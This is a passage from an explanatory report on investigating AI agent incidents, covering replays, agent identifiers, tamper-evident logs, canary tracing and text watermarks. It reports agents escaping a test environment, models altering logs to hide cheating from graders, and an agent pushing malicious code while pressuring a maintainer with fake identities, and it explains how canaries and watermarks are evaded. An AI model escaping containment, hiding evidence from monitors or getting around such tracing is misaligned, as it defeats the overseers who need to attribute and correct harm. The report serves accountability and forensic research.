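Later work improved on this by making models reason about what would have happened otherwise. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) used a prompt that takes a model through this comparison, which raised accuracy in identifying the step from about 17 to 47 per cent for automatically built systems and from 12 to 29 per cent for more complex, hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) created training examples by correcting failed runs and planting errors in successful ones. A small model trained on them outperformed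 much larger commercial models on the benchmark. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

Even a method with a perfect score would not explain the Hugging Face intrusion. In early July OpenAI closed the route its agents had been using to reach the internet, and by 8 July they had found another. Correcting any one step might therefore not have changed the outcome. Under the strict definition, an error is decisive only if correcting it would have prevented the failure, so a run like that can have no decisive error even though a great deal went wrong.

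Some of the causes were not actions by an agent and would not appear in the log of the run that broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff judged that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded a model for using tools it was not supposed to use, which makes such behaviour more likely later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested the same cause in an essay that Forlini quotes.

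Attributing a failure also depends on logs that the agents cannot change. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Investigators elsewhere can't assume their logs are intact, especially if an agent has gained administrator rights on the machine that stores them.

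### Running the incident again

Investigators of an AI incident, unlike those of a burglary, can put the same model back in the same situation and see what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own.

In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access. Rankiteo, a site that gathers reports of security incidents, reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents from seven models over ten runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute reported no resulting harm.

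A mistaken belief that the project was part of a simulation is a poor explanation for the attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute tested this explanation by recreating the scenario. In some of the new runs, the researchers told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This did not make attacks rarer, as it should have if a mistaken belief had caused the original attack. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation too.

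Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also mentioned being in a test more often. They may be less prone to attack, or they may have attacked less because they detected the test. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with a replay, because every replay is a test.

The method is most useful to investigators for checking an operator's story. If a company claims that its agent broke into a ministry on its own initiative after an innocent request, investigators can give the agent the same request many times and count the break-ins. If it broke in a few times in every hundred runs, the story would be plausible.

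If 1,000 replays produce no break-ins, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a company that ran the same task 5,000 times in a week could expect about 15 break-ins. Investigators therefore need to know how many runs there were, as well as what happened in the one that caused harm. OpenAI's review of billions of runs found behaviour that no reasonable number of replays would have produced.

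A replay cannot recreate the original event. Models choose their output partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can soon diverge, and the real internet will have changed since the incident. Investigators also cannot learn from a replay what the operator asked for. If the company gives them a false instruction, they will learn only how the model responds to that instruction.

They also need the exact model. OpenAI stopped using the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion on 25 July and moved its copies into restricted storage, so nobody could repeat that incident without the company's help.

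### Accident or attack?

Suppose two countries are negotiating a maritime border, and the next round of talks opens on a Thursday. On the Tuesday before, security staff at one country's foreign ministry discover that an AI agent copied 3,100 files from their document archive over the weekend. Almost all of the files concern fish catches, but 40 are drafts of the ministry's negotiating position. The agent's traffic came from machines rented by an AI company in the other country.

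The company apologises and explains that a research agent collecting fishery statistics went further than anyone intended. Both an honest company and one working for an intelligence service would say this, so the explanation hardly changes the odds that the incident was deliberate.

The agent's behaviour is more informative. It started on the ministry's public statistics page, tried to get past the login when the site refused it, and made no effort to hide. The staff judge this four times as likely in an accident as in an attack. The loss of the 40 drafts suggests an attack. They were in the same folder as the catch figures, so an agent that copied everything there could have taken them by chance, but the staff think their loss is eight times as likely if somebody wanted them. If an accident and an attack were equally likely at the start, the odds of accident to attack are now 4 to 8, so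 the probability of an accident is one in three.

On Wednesday morning the company sends its logs, which show the agent trying the fisheries websites of 19 other countries over the same weekend. The company could have invented this, but the ministry telephones those countries, and by evening eleven have found the visits in their own records. An intelligence service might have sent the agent to the other sites as cover, but the staff consider the pattern ten times as likely in an accident as in a deliberate operation. The odds of an accident therefore become 40 to 8, and its probability rises to about 83 per cent.

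Most of that increase came from records that the company did not control. It also depended on the company being willing to send its logs overnight and on eleven governments answering the phone. With a standing line for such cases, like the AI incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, the ministry would at least know whom to call.

The minister still faces about a one-in-six chance that this was an attack. Either way, the ministry should fix the security hole, ask the company to preserve its logs and the exact model version, and rework its negotiating position on the assumption that the other side has read it. Expelling diplomats makes sense only if the other government ordered the theft, and disabling the company's servers in return could be unlawful if that government was not responsible.

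Even if this was an accident, 40 confidential drafts are now on a company's computers in the other country. That country's intelligence service may hear about them and ask for copies before Thursday, and it would then have the same material as if it had planned a theft. The ministry can demand that the company delete the drafts, but it cannot check before the talks begin whether the company has done so.

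## Tracing an AI agent to its operator

Someone harmed by an AI agent can see what it did, and the model provider can see which account it ran on, but usually nothing links the harm to the account. If an agent phones pensioners and pretends to be their bank, the victims have phone numbers and perhaps recordings. The provider has the prompts behind each call, but it can't see whom the agent phoned, and thousands of other sessions were running at the same time. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Hugging Face and OpenAI closed it in July 2026 only because they happened to talk.

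Investigators can already trace a single agent to its operator by working through platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues think the main difficulty is the number of cases, since each needs its own investigation across several organisations. Researchers have proposed three ways to shorten the work: agents could carry identifiers, operators could keep records that outsiders can check, and investigators could plant canaries for a provider to find in its logs.

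### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems IDs that work like an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. Each ID would belong to one instance, roughly one chat session with one user, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently. The ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as the deployer's name, the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

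Links between agents could help in a case like the pensioners'. Suppose a user tells one agent to create many others through several providers, and each new agent makes scam calls. If the phone company demands an ID before connecting a call, police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably identify the user through network addresses anyway, so the ID would mainly save time.

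The company that runs the system could issue an ID automatically whenever a session starts. It would have to sign the ID to stop attackers from inventing one, and bind it to that session's output to stop them from attaching a genuine ID to another agent. Without these protections, an ID could do more harm than good, because investigators might accuse an innocent user whose ID somebody had copied. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

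A malicious operator has no reason to give its agent an ID voluntarily. Services could refuse or slow down agents without one, and governments could require IDs for large payments. These measures work when an agent needs a service's cooperation, as it does to place a phone call or move money, but do little against an agent that breaks into a server with a stolen password.

IDs are therefore most useful when a law-abiding operator's agent misbehaves and the victim needs to know whom to contact. Even then, the ID has to stay with the agent. OpenAI's agents left their test environment by a route nobody had planned, so an ID that the environment attached to ordinary traffic might not have been attached to theirs.

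Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service. If ten agents share a key, investigators can't tell from the service's log which of them acted.

Technical standards are at an early stage. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. It describes how automated programs can sign their requests to websites, which look up each program's public key to check the signature. Under another IETF draft, AIMS, agents would get identifiers and credentials much like those companies already give other programs on their servers. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the AIMS drafters, most of the necessary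 standards already exist and only need fitting together.

Otsuka and colleagues are less optimistic because these credentials prove which program is connecting but not what it will do next. No deployed standard can verify a chain in which one agent passes its authority to a second, which passes it to a third. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents at all. It received more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and now plans a demonstration project.

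### What an agent leaves on its own machine

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps, usually using a model they rent from a provider. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

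They recovered session transcripts containing the user's messages, the agent's replies, and its tool calls with their arguments and results. Telegram messages included the sender's name, user ID and the time. Backups of the settings showed how they had changed. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the file, so the contents remained. The disk also held the keys for the user's model provider. An investigator who had seized the machine could use these to ask the provider for the matching account.

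Other evidence was missing. OpenClaw does not save the full text the model received before each decision, and its memory files may have changed since. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the decision. OpenClaw also deletes its running logs after 24 hours. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript.

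The same request could also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing tasks. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five "planes": how the agent reasoned, how its owner had configured it, what information it had, whom it communicated with and what it did. They mapped earlier studies of two other AI systems onto the planes, and every AI-specific trace fit. The planes also work as a checklist of evidence to look for. In the earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen, for example, the investigators had not considered reasoning traces.

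### Records that outsiders can check

OpenClaw wrote all of this evidence itself. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark for auditing such records, finds that in all sixteen agent frameworks it covers, the software that drives the agent is the only writer of the record. Readers could name what had gone wrong from such a record in up to nine runs in ten. But when the researchers altered a record, the best reader noticed only half of the changes.

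The usual protection is a hash chain. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the operator regularly deposits the latest hash with somebody else, it can't secretly rebuild the chain. This takes few resources even at scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

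A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the agent never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented company whose agent e-mails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three e-mails with attachments. Only the company's mail gateway has a record that a fourth was delivered. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

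Zhao therefore recommends that operators route important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own log, then compare that log with the agent's in both directions. In an experiment Zhao cites, a hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

The content of the log matters too. In another of Zhao's examples, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window and the agent e-mails a file to a journalist. The log records only that somebody confirmed something under that user's name. To show that a person approved this e-mail, a separate server would have to record, before the e-mail was sent, who approved which recipient and attachment. The minimum log in the AIMS draft includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

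### HANSARD

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, design a system for a harder case, where the agents expect an investigation and part of the logging system may be helping them. Before the agents start work, the operator signs and publishes a readiness profile. It lists the channels the operator will record, the channels it knows it can't record, and how long it will keep the records. An investigator can later distinguish evidence that the operator never promised to keep from evidence that has disappeared.

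Recorders outside the agents' control log model calls, tool uses, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handovers. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Investigators file anything an agent writes about its own motives as something to explain, never as testimony.

Sardianos and colleagues worry most about what they call attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act among interchangeable members so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Under the strict definition of a decisive error, nobody would then be to blame. Their remedy is to replay the incident with different agents silenced. They write *v*(*S*) for the fall in the probability of harm when investigators silence the group *S*, and compare silencing all the agents, *A*, with silencing them one at a time:

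ρ = [*v*(*A*) − the sum of *v*({*a*}) over every agent *a*] / *v*(*A*)

Suppose two agents each hold a stolen customer list, and either would publish it if the other did not. Silencing one changes nothing, so each scores 0. Silencing both prevents the harm, so ρ is 1. If one agent had to steal the list and the other had to publish it, silencing either would be enough, and ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means the group caused harm that no single member could have prevented. It doesn't prove a conspiracy, because engineers often run duplicate agents for reliability, which produce the same pattern.

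Investigators may claim only as much as their evidence allows:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story pieced together from the traces | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that nobody altered it or left gaps in the recorded channels | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test the cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in separate organisations | Which person or organisation is responsible |

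If the operator did not set up sealed records in advance, no finding can rise above E0, however good the later investigation. This protects people from confident accusations based on one party's log, but it is too strict as a general rule. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records after the event, and neither disputes the result, yet the scheme would treat that result as a hypothesis if they had no sealed records. A dishonest operator could also avoid being named by keeping no records, unless failing to keep them were itself an offence.

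HANSARD is a design, and nobody yet knows whether companies could afford to run it. Sardianos and colleagues would withhold E2 if a provider changed its model without notice, because that makes replays unreliable.

### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues need no cooperation from the operator. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canaries, and the protocol has four steps:

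1. The authority draws up a list of *n* possible signals that suit the situation, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works them into something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read them and sends the *k* signals and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the *k* signals each contains. A session with at least *m* is a match.
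4. The provider ranks the matches and then investigates them itself or returns them to the authority.

Planting the signals is easy when the agent answers messages or phones people, because the authority can take over one side of the conversation. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess the next one. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone.

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as an invented case number in an e-mail, that the provider can find with a plain text search. Any long string that the agent has read can also serve if it is unique within the window, so a victim who discovers an intrusion late might still send the provider the name of a stolen file. In the tests, the search found every planted string that reached the model, but some strings never reached it because software often strips content from a web page before passing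 it on. Visible text survived best. More than 60 per cent of each kind of visible canary got through even when a language model extracted the page's content first.

An operator who wants to hide can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys exact strings. A semantic canary survives rewording because it is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The agent needs this information to do its job, so removing it makes the agent perform worse.

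### Choosing *m* and *k*

Many callers are angry, so anger alone can't serve as a semantic canary that identifies someone, but a particular combination of signals may be rare. Suppose the provider plants five signals (*k* = 5) and detects each one nine times in ten. Suppose also that each signal occurs naturally in a tenth of conversations, independently of the others. If a match requires at least three signals (*m* = 3), the provider finds the right session 99 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 0.9 per cent of the others. If it requires all five (*m* = 5), false matches fall to 0.001 per cent, but the provider finds the right session only 59 per cent of the time. Real signals tend to occur together, so Chocron and colleagues measured these rates instead of calculating them.

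The operator may know the whole method, including the list of *n* signals and the values of *m* and *k*. The only secret is which *k* signals the authority drew. With 30 signals and *k* = 5, there are 142,506 possible draws. An operator who removes a fixed set of *s* signals from everything the agent reads escapes if at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the drawn signals are in that set. The probability is the sum, for every ℓ from *k* − *m* + 1 up to the smaller of *k* and *s*, of

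C(*s*, ℓ) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − ℓ) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If *m* is 3 and the provider detects every signal that remains, removing 10 of the 30 signals gives the operator a 19 per cent chance of escape, and removing 15 gives 50 per cent. To be certain, the operator must remove 28, and by then little useful information is left. An authority that reused the same five signals would lose this protection as soon as one operator worked them out.

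### How well the canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on three kinds of agent. The communication test used synthetic twelve-message conversations, the web test used pages from a public archive, and in the cyber test an agent tried to solve fifteen hacking exercises. The table gives results for *k* = 5.

| Agent | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed signals | False matches |
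|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so a signal usually survives somewhere. But conversations are short, and an operator who knew the list of signals defeated most searches. Using more signals helps. With *k* = 9, the provider still found 92 per cent of rewritten conversations at *m* = 2, but only 47 per cent at *m* = 4.

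Evasion had drawbacks for the operator. The targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28 per cent of the names in them, which would hinder a scammer who has to remember what a victim said. The hacking agent solved 39 per cent of its exercises on pages with six signals, but only 17 per cent once the operator's software had rewritten those pages. An operator could also discard every conversation that contained *m* signals from the full list. At the settings in the test (*k* = 9, *m* = 6), that meant discarding 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

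Small models did the rewriting, and a better-equipped operator with a stronger model might change the signals while losing fewer details. The cyber false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and cyber tests, the marked material was also longer than the unmarked material, which gave the detector more to analyze and may have raised its score.

Even a low false-match rate produces many wrong matches when a model is popular. If 100,000 sessions are active in the window, a rate of 1.5 per cent produces 1,500 wrong matches and one right one. The strict communication setting, *k* = 9 and *m* = 6, found 79 per cent of marked conversations, but its false-match rate of 0.20 per cent would still produce 200 wrong matches. The authority could reach the agent a second time with a fresh draw and keep only the accounts that matched twice. If the errors were independent, fewer than one wrong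 account would remain on average, and the right one would remain about 62 per cent of the time.

A semantic match is a lead that needs further evidence. A match on a long random string is much stronger evidence, since an unrelated session would almost never contain the same string.

### Five difficult cases

*Self-hosted models.* A canary search can't reach a model running on the operator's own machines, but it still covers open-weight models on a hosting company's servers, and an assistant like OpenClaw when it calls a rented model. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, but a criminal would ignore it. If police can seize the machine, they might still find a canary string planted by a victim in the agent's transcripts.

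Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act under its ID, so both the ID and the provider's account records point to the victim of the theft. A canary search still finds the correct session. The provider can then stop that session and check whether its network address and prompts resemble the customer's normal use. Outside records help only if they include more than the account name, as the unexplained fourth e-mail in Zhao's example shows.

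A dishonest provider could issue false IDs or falsely report that it found no match. Chocron and colleagues assume the provider is honest. An authority could test a provider by running its own agent under an ordinary account, planting canaries and asking the provider to search for them. A provider that missed them would be careless or lying, but one that protected only a single favoured client would pass. HANSARD partly addresses this by having each organisation continuously publish hashes of its log. If a provider later altered an entry, its log would no longer match the hashes, but the hashes would not reveal a session it never recorded.

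The technical standards are not split along national lines. Ni and Liu (2026), who work for the Chinese company Huawei, wrote *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a draft on agent identity, for the IETF working group that also handles AIMS. Laws differ more. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may break China's rules on labelling AI content. Under HANSARD, a provider discloses the contents of its log only under legal process, which may be slow or unavailable when the provider is in another country.

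A canary request also reveals to the foreign provider what the investigators planted and when. The protocol relies on the provider to keep this from the operator, which may be unrealistic if the operator works for the provider's own government.

Even a search without a match can mislead. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent uses a domestic provider, a 30 per cent chance that it uses a foreign provider that won't cooperate, and a 20 per cent chance that it runs on the operator's own machines. The domestic providers search, with a 96 per cent chance of finding the session if it is there, and find nothing. The probability that the agent uses the foreign provider rises to 58 per cent, but the operator could still be in any country, because people anywhere can rent a foreign model.

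IDs could reduce the privacy of everyone who carries one, because websites could record them and track a person's agent as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also fear that governments would force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. Detailed logs create a similar risk, so Zhao recommends that the second record contain only what an auditor needs. HANSARD keeps hashes for years but allows the content to expire sooner.

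Canaries require no registration, and the provider runs the search internally. But to find one agent, the provider has to scan every session in the time window for traits such as a caller's mood. Chocron and colleagues want the provider to accept requests only from authorised parties, limit the number of requests and record each one for auditors. Even with the strict setting, a search of 100,000 sessions would flag the conversations of about 200 uninvolved people for review, and somebody would have to decide how much of each conversation a reviewer may read.

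## Tracing content to the AI system that made it

Sometimes investigators' only evidence is something an AI system may have produced, such as a photograph of a burning oil terminal, a recorded phone call or a letter to voters. Canaries and agent identifiers are little help here, because they trace an agent through what it reads and where it connects. AI companies can instead mark their systems' output. A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it has changed. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the output itself that a detector can recognise. If the output has neither, analysts can look for a model fingerprint, which is the set of characteristic traces a system leaves without anyone adding them.

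### Signed records

The main standard for provenance records is *Content Credentials*, a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The tool that writes a record can be hardware, such as a camera, or software, such as an AI service. It collects statements about the file, for example that an AI model generated it, adds a hash of the file's contents, and signs the whole bundle with a private key.

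A program that reads the record makes four checks:

1. It recomputes the hash from the file. A different result means that somebody has changed the file since the signing.
2. It checks the signature with the signer's public key.
3. It looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.
4. It checks the time-stamp, which shows whether the signer's credentials were valid at that moment. Old records can therefore remain verifiable after the credentials expire.

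According to C2PA (2025), the authorities that issue the time-stamps have their own trust list, which makes it harder for a signer to backdate a record.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signed statements are true. If someone photographs a computer screen with a camera that signs its pictures, the record will correctly name the camera, whatever was on the screen.

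Records are also easy to lose, and OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot of the oil terminal photograph would have no record, but most genuine photographs have none either, so investigators learn almost nothing from a missing record. OpenAI therefore also adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to its images. The watermark is in the picture itself, so it can survive the loss of the record.

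### Counting green words

Copying and pasting text drops any record of its origin stored in the file, so tracing the text requires a watermark in the wording itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known early scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers don't notice because the lists change with every token. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

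If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *N* words should contain about γ*N* green words by chance. The usual test, which *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out, measures how far the actual count *S* is above that number:

*z* = (*S* − γ*N*) / √(*N*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of words are green by chance and a 200-word letter contains 80 green words. The expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Under a normal approximation, about one in two million unmarked letters would score that high.

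The normal curve is only an approximation. An exact calculation for 80 or more green words gives about one in 450,000, more than four times the curve's estimate. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found the same kind of error in practice. At three settings, the *z*-test wrongly flagged 11.2, 6.8 and 2.4 per cent of 500 texts, each time more than the theory predicted.

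Editing weakens the mark quickly, because each green list depends on the words before it. Suppose somebody replaces a quarter of the letter's words at random. If each list depends on one preceding word, a word still contributes only if neither it nor its predecessor has changed. That leaves 56 per cent of the words (0.75²), and *z* falls to about 2.8. If each list depends on four preceding words, only 24 per cent still contribute (0.75⁵), and *z* falls to about 1.2, which an unmarked letter would often reach. Designers still prefer to use more preceding words, partly because outsiders can work out the rules more easily when the lists depend on only a few.

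### SynthID

The green-list scheme slightly changes what the model writes. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, to avoid this. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a random-looking score, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match.

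A simplified version of the watermark has one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1. Suppose the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the scores make no difference. When it draws both words, the winner has a score of 1 three times in four. The average score of the chosen words is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.5. Over 200 such choices, that is 3.5 standard deviations above chance. The scores favour each word equally often, so over many sentences "grey" appears about as often as it would without the watermark.

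Text with few free choices carries little or no watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "2 + 2 =". If the model is 98 per cent sure of one word, it draws two different candidates only 4 per cent of the time. Over two hundred such choices, the average score is just 0.3 standard deviations above chance, too little for any detector to distinguish from luck.

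Google tested whether the mark affects quality by serving marked answers to some users of Gemini, its chatbot, and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. Anthropic reports that the ratings did not differ significantly, and that human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Neither test measured how often the detector finds the mark.

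OpenAI has published detection rates for its own text watermark. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17 per cent.

### What companies mark in 2026

Use of both methods grew quickly in 2026. PPC Land reports that Google had put SynthID into more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners. Anthropic began marking text with a version of SynthID-Text in models released after 2 August, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models too. The table shows current practice at the three companies.

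| Company | Images and other media | Text | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, video and audio | SynthID-Text in Gemini | Anyone can check images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | C2PA records and SynthID in images | Optional for API customers; in October, OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks | Anyone can check images; researchers get the text detector first |
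| Anthropic | C2PA records in supported files | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Anyone can check files; only approved organisations can check text |

These arrangements leave gaps. Under the October plan, a customer using OpenAI's models through the API could get unmarked text by not opting in. Text from six of the older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if the user changes certain randomness settings.

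Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a model carries a watermark at all. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In the test, a model copies a number and then picks one of four fruits. A watermark makes each choice depend on the preceding text, so the fruit the model picks most often should change with the number. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the test and found no sign of a watermark.

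An experiment on an open model revealed one possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a choice that follows a passage that has already appeared in the same text, because the same scores would come up again. If the software also counts the user's prompt as part of that text, a model that copies a number from the prompt makes its next choice without a mark, and the test then checks that unmarked choice for the watermark. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

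Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to write the number in a new form. Fable's preferences shifted by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were still unmarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also shifted by 0.59. After Anthropic marked the two Claude models, one of them shifted as much as Fable without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but a government would still need Anthropic's key or cooperation to verify the company's statement.

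### An AI, this model or this account

An investigator who finds a mark may want to conclude that an AI made the item, that a particular company's model made it, or that it came from a particular customer's account. These claims need different evidence.

Any company's watermark is evidence that an AI made a text, but a missing watermark doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's detector can't recognise another company's watermark, so an investigator would have to test the letter to voters with every company's key, and would still miss models that have no watermark. Some firms, such as Pangram, offer detectors that need no key and look for fingerprints. Anthropic's examples of fingerprints include the word "quietly", which AI models in general use more than readers might expect. People can pick up such habits from what they read, and a user can tell a model to avoid them, so fingerprints are weaker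 evidence than a watermark, which is a secret pattern that nobody produces by accident.

A watermark found with Anthropic's key, or a record signed with Anthropic's certificate, shows only that Claude was probably involved at some stage. If a foreign ministry asks Claude to translate a speech that a diplomat wrote, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on those drafts. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves so few of Claude's choices in the text that the detector may find no watermark.

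Watermarks could also help identify the source of a model's training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) shows that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the pattern, which counting green words can reveal. In the distillation dispute, American companies could look for their own watermarks in the output of the Chinese models they say were distilled from theirs. Finding one would be evidence about what the models had learned, which provider logs can't supply. The test would work only for text the companies had marked before the alleged distillation, and most of the requests in the September advisory came too early. A Chinese developer might also have collected marked text from public web pages without sending the American company any requests.

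Anthropic's watermark and file record contain nothing about the user, so neither identifies the account that made the content. Police can still use the watermark to work out which company to approach, and the company can search its logs for the text. The search will fail if the user rewrote the text or the logs have expired.

A provider could instead give each account its own key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) develops marks of this kind. If a provider tests the 80-green-word letter against a million keys, at one chance in 450,000 each, it should expect about two innocent accounts to match as well as the guilty one. A longer text makes false matches much less likely. With 120 green words out of 300, the chance that even one innocent account among the million would match is about 0.8 per cent. Such marks would also let a provider, or a government with power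 over it, trace pamphlets and anonymous complaints written with the model's help.

### False alarms

Suppose an election authority receives 10,000 letters about a new voting system and suspects somebody is using AI to simulate public anger. OpenAI's models wrote 200 of the letters, all of them marked and unedited. At OpenAI's published rates, the detector flags 160 of the 200 and, by mistake, 98 of the other 9,800, so only 62 per cent of the flagged letters come from OpenAI's models. If the campaign's organisers had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag 34 of their letters and the same 98 others, and the share would fall to 26 per cent.

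The authority could reduce the false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more of the marked letters. A better option is to look for other evidence that the flagged letters belong together, such as similar arguments or the same sending address. If it accused individual authors because of the flag alone, it would accuse 98 people who had written their own letters or used another company's model.

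### Removing a mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can stop a determined attacker from removing it if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered text is still as good an answer to the original prompt. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality and, if repeated enough, could lead to almost any good answer.

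Under these assumptions, the attacker can keep making random changes to the text and reject any that make it worse. Marked texts must be a small fraction of all good answers, or the detector would also flag much unmarked writing. After enough changes, the text will therefore almost certainly have lost its mark. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which scheme the company uses.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three schemes, using text from Llama 2, a small open model. The average *z*-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final scores are below 1.645, the usual threshold for a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of texts. GPT-4 judged the originals to be only slightly better in quality.

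Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, accept the proof but dispute its assumptions. They altered watermarked texts for up to 1,000 steps and then asked language models which of two starting texts each altered version came from. Between them, the models got all 4,555 cases right, so the texts had not moved as far from their starting points as the proof assumes. Automated quality judges were also unreliable, and the best scored 77 per cent against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent after human reviewers rejected texts whose quality had dropped.

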